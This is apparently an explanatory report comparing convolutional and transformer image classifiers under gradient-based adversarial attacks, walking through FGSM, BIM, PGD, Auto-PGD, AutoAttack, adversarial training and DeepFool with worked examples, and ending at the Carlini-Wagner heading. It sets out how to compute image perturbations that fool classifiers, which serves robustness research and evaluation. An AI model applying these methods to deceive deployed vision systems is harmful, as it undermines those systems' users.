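# Are convolutional or transformer image classifiers more robust to gradient-based attacks?

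## Two kinds of image classifier and what an adversarial image is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For more than a decade the best classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on labelled examples. The two main families are convolutional networks (CNNs), which build up a description of the picture from small local filters, and vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the picture into patches and relate the patches to one another.

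Someone who knows the weights of either kind of classifier can calculate a small change to the picture, often too small to see, that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Some researchers find that transformers resist such changes better than convolutional networks do. Others find that this advantage disappears when the attacker can make larger changes or searches harder, and a third group attributes the difference to training, not architecture.

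### From pixels to a loss

The network receives a photograph as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. At the usual ImageNet size of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. This report calls the list x.

The network turns x into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

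softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a cat picture the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for car. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the predicted label is cat.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network classified this picture. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Here it is 0.17. If the logits had been 1, 2 and 0, the probability of cat would have been 0.24, the loss would have been 1.41, and the network would have labelled the picture "dog".

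Training calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the image instead. This gives the input gradient g, which has 150,528 entries, one for each value in the image. An entry is positive if raising that value slightly would raise the loss, and negative if lowering it slightly would.

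For a small change δ, the new loss is roughly the old loss plus the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Tiny changes can raise the loss a lot because these products add up. Suppose every entry of g has size 0.001, and the attacker moves every value by 4/255 in whichever direction raises the loss. The estimated rise is 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.4, which is more than enough to make the classifier get the cat picture above wrong. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the loss by about 0.006. The estimate holds only close to the original picture, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

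### Convolutional networks

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network places it over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products, and repeats this at the next spot with the same weights. Each layer has many such filters, and each filter produces its own map of responses. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

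*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, the standard example. Its first layer slides 7 by 7 filters across a 224 by 224 picture, two pixels at a time, producing 112 by 112 maps. Later layers, mostly with 3 by 3 filters, shrink the maps in stages to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 on a side, while the number of maps grows. The network then averages each map and computes 1,000 logits from the averages. A filter in an early layer responds to a small spot, but after this much shrinking, each value in the last maps depends on a large part of the picture.

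Shortcut connections allow ResNet to be very deep. The idea was older, but He and colleagues used it in a very simple form. Every few layers, the network adds a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. They found that without shortcuts, a 34-layer network had a higher error on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had the lower error (25.0% against 27.9%). Transformers also use shortcut connections.

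### Vision transformers

The transformer was designed for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Its model, ViT, cuts a 224 by 224 image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels square. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, so the 196 patches hold the same 150,528 values as before. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, the patch embedding. The network adds a learned vector to each embedding to mark the patch's position, and puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It computes the logits from the class token's final state.

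In between come layers of self-attention. From each vector in the sequence the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with every key, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value flows into the updated vector. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, give the formula, in which Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices and d is the length of a query:

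Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

A patch in one corner can therefore draw on a patch in the opposite corner in the first layer, whereas a ResNet would need many layers to connect them. But a ViT starts with almost no built-in information about image structure, so it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, it was a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. It became more accurate than them only after pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images.

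DeiT (Touvron et al.) has the same architecture as ViT, but its training recipe requires no images beyond ImageNet. Some versions are also trained to imitate the outputs of a second classifier, called a "teacher", and the teacher that worked best was a convolutional network. ViT-B and DeiT-B can therefore differ greatly in training data and method despite having the same architecture.

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) brings back some of the structure of a convolutional network. It starts from patches of only 4 by 4 pixels and lets each patch attend only to others in the same window of 7 by 7 patches. In the next layer the windows shift by about half their width, so that information can pass between neighbouring windows. The network merges neighbouring patches between stages, and for a 224-pixel image the grids measure 56, 28, 14 and 7 on a side, as in ResNet. Windows also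 reduce the number of comparisons. In the first stage, which has 3,136 patches, windowed attention compares about 154,000 pairs, while full attention would compare nearly 10 million.

### Where the line blurs

Convolutional networks have also borrowed from transformers. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) investigated how much of the transformers' lead in accuracy came from attention. They changed a ResNet-50 one design choice at a time until it resembled Swin, without adding attention. They replaced the opening layer with a 4 by 4 patch layer and enlarged the filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, with each filter acting on a single map. They also replaced ReLU, an older function with a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, which is smooth, and batch normalisation with the transformer's layer normalisation. The result, ConvNeXt, is a pure convolutional network that competes with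 Swin on accuracy.

The first step left the architecture alone. Training the old ResNet-50 by the transformers' recipe (more passes over the data, a different optimiser and heavier distortion of the training pictures) raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. The later changes, before the switch of normalisation, brought it to 81.4%, above Swin-T, the smallest of the Swin models. Training therefore accounted for about half of the gain up to that point. These figures measure ordinary accuracy, not resistance to attack, but they show that comparing a ResNet from 2015 with a transformer from 2021 means comparing training recipes as well as architectures.

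Some classifiers are outright hybrids. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built one by feeding a ViT the output maps of a ResNet instead of raw patches. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, treat ViT and ConvNeXt as the two extremes of modern design, then give both a short stack of ordinary convolutions at the input. Even the plain ViT's patch step is mathematically a convolution whose filter is 16 pixels wide and moves 16 pixels at a time. Researchers classify borderline cases differently. Swin usually counts as a transformer because its layers use attention, but Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, list it as a hybrid. This choice affects which models an average over "transformers" includes.

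### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two research groups independently found in 2013 that gradients are effective for making such images, and one of the groups coined the name. The changes can be very small. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference of one grey level in 255.

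A threat model specifies what "slightly" and "wrongly" mean. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Untargeted attacks are easier because, on ImageNet, any of 999 wrong labels will do. Shao and colleagues use untargeted attacks to compare the two families.

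A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs, or build an attack on another model and hope it transfers. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it because a defence that depends on secrecy fails when the secret gets out, and because a model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands the weaker black-box ones, but not necessarily the reverse.

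An attacker's capabilities are defined mostly by how much it may change the image. Carlini and colleagues count a changed image x′ as a valid adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures its distance from the original image x and ε is the budget. An attacker can fix ε and look for the worst error within it, or look for the smallest change that causes any error. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) call these fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks in *AttackBench*.

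A success rate quoted without these details has no clear meaning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes this point about attacks in general. Robustness to natural corruption such as blur, snow or sensor noise is a separate quantity, because nobody selected those changes to cause an error, whereas an attacker searches for the worst change the budget allows.

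### Measuring the size of a change

Almost all of this research takes D to be one of four norms of the difference δ = x′ − x. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that differ. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. Carlini and Wagner, among others, count pixels instead of values for ℓ0, so a pixel with all three colours altered counts as 1 instead of 3.

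A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Moving each of them by 4/255 produces a change with an ℓ∞ size of 4/255, an ℓ2 size of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1, and an ℓ1 size of 150,528 × 4/255, or about 2,361. A second change to the same image moves just four values, each from 0 to 1. The table compares both changes with the budgets that Singh and colleagues use for ImageNet, which are common.

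| Norm | All 150,528 values moved by 4/255 | Four values moved from 0 to 1 | Budget in Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 150,528 | 4 | none |
| ℓ1 | 2,361 | 4 | 75 |
| ℓ2 | 6.1 | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 1 | 4/255 |

The faint change over the whole picture just fits the ℓ∞ budget, but it exceeds the ℓ2 budget by a factor of three and the ℓ1 budget by a factor of more than thirty. The four bright dots fit the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets but exceed the ℓ∞ budget by a factor of 64. Budgets in different norms therefore allow different sets of images, which overlap, but no one set contains the others. A model can do well on one set and badly on another. For example, the networks that Singh and colleagues trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 were much less robust to ℓ1 changes of 75.

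ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets also can't be compared directly across image sizes. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1 on a 224 by 224 pixel image, but only 0.87 on a 32 by 32 image, the size used in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

No norm exactly matches human eyesight, and real attackers don't have to stay within the limits set by any of them. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited", but defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

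The last source of confusion is scale, because some papers state ℓ∞ budgets in grey levels and others on a 0-to-1 scale. Multiplying the second kind by 255 converts it to grey levels. A budget of 0.031 is about 8/255, or eight grey levels, and 0.062 is about 16/255. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level, which an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store, because rounding to whole levels restores the original picture. Carlini and Wagner round their adversarial images before counting a success, and they say earlier work had largely ignored the problem. An attack at 0.001 without rounding still measures how sensitive the network is as a mathematical function, but nobody could carry it out with an 8-bit image file.

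## Attacks within a fixed budget: FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack

Every fixed-budget attack tries to solve the same optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Here f is the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss. The first condition is the budget, and the second keeps the result a valid image. The attacker wants a wrong label, but the label has no useful gradient because it stays the same under almost every tiny change and then jumps. The loss changes gradually, so the attacker follows its gradient instead. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call the loss a surrogate, and a badly chosen surrogate can make a model look more robust than it is.

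The problem is the same whatever the architecture of f, so an attack that needs only the input gradient runs unchanged on a convolutional network or a transformer. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports results for the same attacks on both.

### One step: FGSM

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It maximises the linear approximation of the loss, L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

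Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximise the sum one term at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Together these choices give

δ = ε · sign(g)

and the estimated loss rises by ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|, which no other change within the budget can beat. The attack ignores how large each gᵢ is because, once one value has moved by ε, moving all the others by ε is free.

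Every change to an input value counts toward an ℓ2 budget, so the attack is stronger if it makes larger changes where the gradient is larger. The best linear step is δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, the gradient scaled to length ε.

For a linear classifier the approximation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the FGSM images at ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks are also vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this, finding that the networks it examined were less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM can still fool such a network, but its single gradient predicts the loss poorly at the edge of the budget.

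Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) observed this limit in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3 at a budget of only two grey levels, but raising the budget to 32 levels hardly lowered accuracy further.

### Many small steps: BIM

Kurakin and colleagues' remedy was the basic iterative method (BIM), which other researchers also call iterative FGSM or I-FGSM. It starts at the original image, takes a small sign step, recomputes the gradient and repeats:

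x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

Here α is the step size and gₜ is the gradient at xₜ. After each step, Clip keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and within the valid pixel range. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for a budget of 4 levels and 20 for a budget of 16.

A toy model with two pixels shows the procedure at work. Call the pixels a and b, measured in grey levels, and let the model have two classes, cat and dog. The dog logit is always 0, and the cat logit is

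m = 2 − 0.25(a − 100) + 0.1 · b · (101 − a)

The model predicts "cat" when m is positive. The image shows a cat and has a = 100 and b = 2, so m = 2.2 and the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = 0.11. The step is 3 levels. The budget is 4 levels, so a must stay between 96 and 104, and b between 0 and 6.

| Step | Direction of a, b | Before clipping | After clipping | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
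| Start | | | (100, 2) | 2.20 | 0.11 |
| 1 | up, down | (103, −1) | (103, 0) | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | up, up | (106, 3) | (104, 3) | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 3 | up, up | (107, 6) | (104, 6) | −0.80 | 1.17 |

At the start, lowering b raises the loss. Once a passes 101, the last term of m changes sign, and raising b raises the loss instead. BIM adjusts to this change because it recomputes the gradient at the second step, and by the third step the model outputs "dog". FGSM uses only the first gradient, so it jumps to (104, −2), which clips to (104, 0), where m is 1.0 and the model still outputs "cat".

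Real networks show the same gap. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) ran white-box attacks on Inception v3. FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and the iterative version on 100%.

### PGD, and what separates it from BIM

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general method for optimising within limits: take a gradient step, then move to the nearest allowed point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their update for an ℓ∞ budget is

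xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where Π is the projection onto the allowed set. For ℓ∞, the nearest allowed point is the one that clipping gives, so this is the same update as BIM's. The two attacks differ in where they begin. BIM begins at the original image, while PGD begins at a random point within the budget. That makes it worth running PGD several times from different points and keeping the best result, whereas BIM would repeat the same path every time. In the toy example, a random start at (102, 5) reaches (104, 6) in a single step.

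PGD also works with other norms. For an ℓ2 budget, the step is α · g/‖g‖₂. If the total change δ is longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂. Clipping then keeps the pixel values valid.

Researchers do not use the names consistently. Croce and Hein count an attack as PGD whether it starts at the image or at a random point. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes an iterative FGSM whose step is ε divided by the number of steps, so the perturbation stays within the budget without clipping. A label such as "PGD-20" in a results table usually gives the number of steps but not the step size, starting point or number of restarts.

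Dong and colleagues added momentum to BIM. Their attack, MI-FGSM or MIM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + gₜ/‖gₜ‖₁,  xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁)

With μ = 0, this is BIM. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm stops one step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. Momentum barely helped when Dong and colleagues attacked a model directly, since BIM already succeeded on nearly every image, but images made with momentum fooled other models more often.

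### How PGD can fail

An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so robust accuracy measured with any attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. If the attack is badly run, that limit can be far too high.

The simplest mistake is to use too few steps or make them too small. Ten steps of a tenth of a grey level can change a pixel by at most one level, whatever the budget. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with steps of 2 levels and a budget of 8. The network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. But Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so a thousand-step attack may be barely stronger than a much shorter one.

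Bad starting points are harder to detect. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were all very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that the starting point matters a great deal for some models. One of these was trained with logit squeezing, which leaves the loss surface full of small peaks where an attack can get stuck. The table compares this model's accuracy on MNIST with that of an adversarially trained network, at a budget of 76.5/255.

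| PGD settings | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 2.55 levels, 1 start | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of 50 levels, 1 start | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of 50 levels, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

Someone who saw only the first row, which used the default settings, would have concluded that logit squeezing works. The conjecture holds up much better for the adversarially trained network, although even that network lost seven points.

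The loss itself can also fail. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇zᵢ

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term nearly vanishes. On paper this is harmless, because the sign of a tiny number is still its sign. But computers store numbers with limited precision.

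Multiplying the logits of the earlier cat picture (3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for car) by 10 leaves the predicted label unchanged but lowers the probability of dog to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of cat rounds to exactly 1, so the first term of the gradient disappears while the dog term remains, and the attack follows a distorted direction. Multiplying by 100 instead lowers the probability of dog to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the whole gradient becomes zero and the attack's steps no longer change the image.

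Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD became far more effective when they divided the logits by a constant. This is a form of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a model look robust. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the rounding errors and proposes rescaling the logits at each step according to the gap between the two largest.

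### APGD and the DLR loss

Croce and Hein dealt with the step size and the loss separately. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) chooses its own step size, so the user sets only the number of iterations. It begins with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 iterations these come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

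- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD did not halve the step there.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best image found so far. The search therefore starts broad and later refines the best candidate. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

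To replace cross-entropy, they proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. For the cat picture with logits 3, 1 and 0, the loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = −0.67. Multiplying the logits by 10 or 100 leaves the loss unchanged because the factor cancels. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is correct and becomes positive when it is wrong. A targeted version replaces the largest other logit with the logit of a class the attacker chooses and adjusts the denominator. Yu and colleagues object that DLR ignores the information in all but a few of the logits.

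Croce and Hein compared the two changes on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy, the PGD variant that was most often the strongest left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Switching that variant to DLR lowered the average to 50.47%. Switching to APGD but keeping cross-entropy lowered it only to 54.00%, and making both changes lowered it to 48.53%. On these models, improving the loss strengthened the attack more than improving the step size.

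Cinà and colleagues independently compared attacks using a score that reaches 100% when an attack matches the best result of all the attacks they tried on every image. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted versions of APGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. BIM scored 94.6%, and FGSM was among the worst at 62.9%. The choice of software could matter more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet, one library's version of APGD, which used the DLR loss by default, scored 97%, while the original code, which used cross-entropy, scored 39.1%.

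### AutoAttack

Even a good attack can fail completely on a particular model, so Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack. Its settings are the same for every model:

- APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, for 100 iterations from a single start.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, run against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, run against nine wrong classes in the same way.
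- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks is important because one can fail on a model that another breaks. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under APGD with DLR. On another, FAB fooled the model on no images, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%. Square Attack is especially useful where gradients are misleading, since it does not use them.

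Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defence papers, not counting randomised defences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The largest drop was for an MNIST defence, from 64.25% to 0%. For the remaining model, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original test had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Defences based on adversarial training usually lost only a few points, as when Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

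AutoAttack soon became the standard test. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses it but also invites attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack flags that its result may be too high. Some researchers run versions that need less computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, so its figures are not strictly comparable with those from the full AutoAttack.

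*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors spot almost all of the altered images. This is a fair point about practical danger, though AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection and a real attacker might. It matters less for comparing architectures, where the aim is to find which classifier loses more accuracy under the same attack.

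Weak attacks can overstate the robustness of both models in such comparisons and distort the gap between them. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with and without an added module, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Without module | With module | Difference |
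|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.96% | 62.43% | 5.47 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 58.66% | 9.54 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.50 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.00 |

Five times as many PGD steps left the module's apparent benefit almost unchanged. AutoAttack removed two thirds of it.

### Adversarial training

These attacks are also the main ingredient of the most successful defence. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a problem with two layers:

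min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, S is the set of changes the budget allows, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attack problem from the start of this section. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the attacked images instead of the originals. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images.

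Changing the weights also changes which δ is worst, so it isn't obvious that this should work. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that if the loss is smooth and δ is a true maximiser, the weight gradient computed at that δ gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for a network with ReLU units and an attack of a few steps, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

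The choice of inner attack has a large effect on robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, which reduced one MNIST network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, a network trained on FGSM images can learn to recognise the narrow set of images FGSM produces but remain defenceless against PGD. They trained with 7 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, and Gonçalves and colleagues still use the same formula with 10 steps. With 7 steps, each weight update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

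## Attacks that seek the smallest change: DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

A minimum-norm attack swaps the goal and the limit of the fixed-budget problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to argmaxₖ fₖ(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Here fₖ is the logit of class k. The attack produces a distance for each image. The robust accuracy at any budget ε is the fraction of images whose distance exceeds ε, so the same distances work for every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each one.

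Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that this problem is NP-hard, and that the exact solvers that exist for some networks are far too slow for large ones. Attacks therefore approximate the answer. The distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, just as accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026).

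### The distance to a flat boundary

The problem has an exact solution when the classifier is linear. Take a model with two pixels, a and b, on the 0-to-1 scale, and the score

s = 3a + 4b − 1.5

The model outputs "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when it is negative. An image with a = b = 0.5 has a score of s = 2, so the attacker has to lower the score by 2 to reach the decision boundary, the straight line where s = 0. The smallest change that does this depends on the norm used to measure it.

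| Norm | Smallest change to (a, b) | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.286, −0.286) | 2/7, or about 0.286 |

Under ℓ1, the smallest change alters only b, which has the larger weight. Under ℓ2, each pixel changes in proportion to its weight. Under ℓ∞, both pixels change by the same amount, as in FGSM. In general, the ℓp distance is |s|/‖w‖_q, where w is the list of weights and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Here |s| is 2 and w is (3, 4), so the distance is 2/4 under ℓ1 (dividing by the largest weight), 2/5 under ℓ2 (dividing by the Euclidean length of w), and 2/7 under ℓ∞ (dividing by the sum of the weights).

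A second model with the same score of 2 but weights (5, 0) has its boundary 0.4 away in all three norms. The two models are equally robust under ℓ2, but the first is easier to fool under ℓ∞ and the second is easier to fool under ℓ1.

The gap can be much wider for real images. A linear model that spreads its weights evenly over 150,528 input values has an ℓ∞ distance 388 times smaller than its ℓ2 distance, while the two distances are equal for a model that puts all its weight on one value. A convolutional network and a transformer could therefore have equal distances in one norm and very different distances in another.

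### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended the solution for linear classifiers to neural networks. It treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

With many classes there are many boundaries, one between the original label y and each other class k. The attack needs two quantities for each:

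f′ₖ = fₖ − f_y  and  w′ₖ = ∇fₖ − ∇f_y

The estimated distance to the boundary with class k is |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖₂. DeepFool picks the class l with the smallest distance and takes the step

r = (|f′ₗ| / ‖w′ₗ‖₂²) · w′ₗ

The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. The cat picture has logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for car. If w′ has length 4 for dog and 10 for car, the dog boundary is 2/4 = 0.5 away and the car boundary is 3/10 = 0.3 away, so DeepFool steps towards "car".

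These steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the total change by 1.02 to push the image across. For ℓ∞, the step becomes (|f′ₗ|/‖w′ₗ‖₁) · sign(w′ₗ), where l is the class whose approximate boundary is nearest in ℓ∞ distance. This is a sign step, as in FGSM, but its length depends on the distance to the boundary.

DeepFool is greedy, and the DeepFool paper notes that the attack may not find the smallest change. The curved two-pixel model from the previous section shows why. The starting image is (100, 2) in grey levels, with m = 2.2, and the label changes when m falls below 0.

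| Step | Position (a, b) | m | ℓ2 distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (100, 2) | 2.20 | 0 |
| 1 | (104.7, 1.0) | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| 2 | (105.3, 1.7) | −0.05 | 5.3 |

DeepFool fools the model in two steps, with a total change of 5.3 levels. But the boundary passes near (103.8, 3.7), which is only 4.2 levels from the start. The first step lowered b because that helped at the original image, and the second step only partly corrected this. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it does not search for a closer point.

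To summarise a classifier's robustness in one number, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the length of each change by the length of its image and averaged over the test set D:

ρ = (1/|D|) Σ ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

For GoogLeNet, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, ρ was 0.0019. A 224 by 224 image in which every value is 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of 194, so this ratio corresponds to an ℓ2 change of about 0.37, well under the common budget of 2. The ratio depends on brightness, since the same change gives half the ratio on an image with values twice as large.

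With FGSM the estimate for GoogLeNet was 0.047, about 25 times DeepFool's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM because it used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. An older minimum-norm attack, L-BFGS, came much closer to DeepFool. On one CIFAR-10 network it gave 0.024 against DeepFool's 0.023, but took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took 1.1 seconds.

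A poor estimate can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained that CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM images, and its robustness, measured with DeepFool, fell at first. Measurements with FGSM missed this fall and later exaggerated the benefit of the training.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that DeepFool cannot target a chosen label. DeepFool also needs a gradient for every class it considers, so the CleverHans version lets the user limit the number of classes. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) generalises the method to find smaller ℓ2 changes while keeping computation low.

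### The Carlini-Wagner attack

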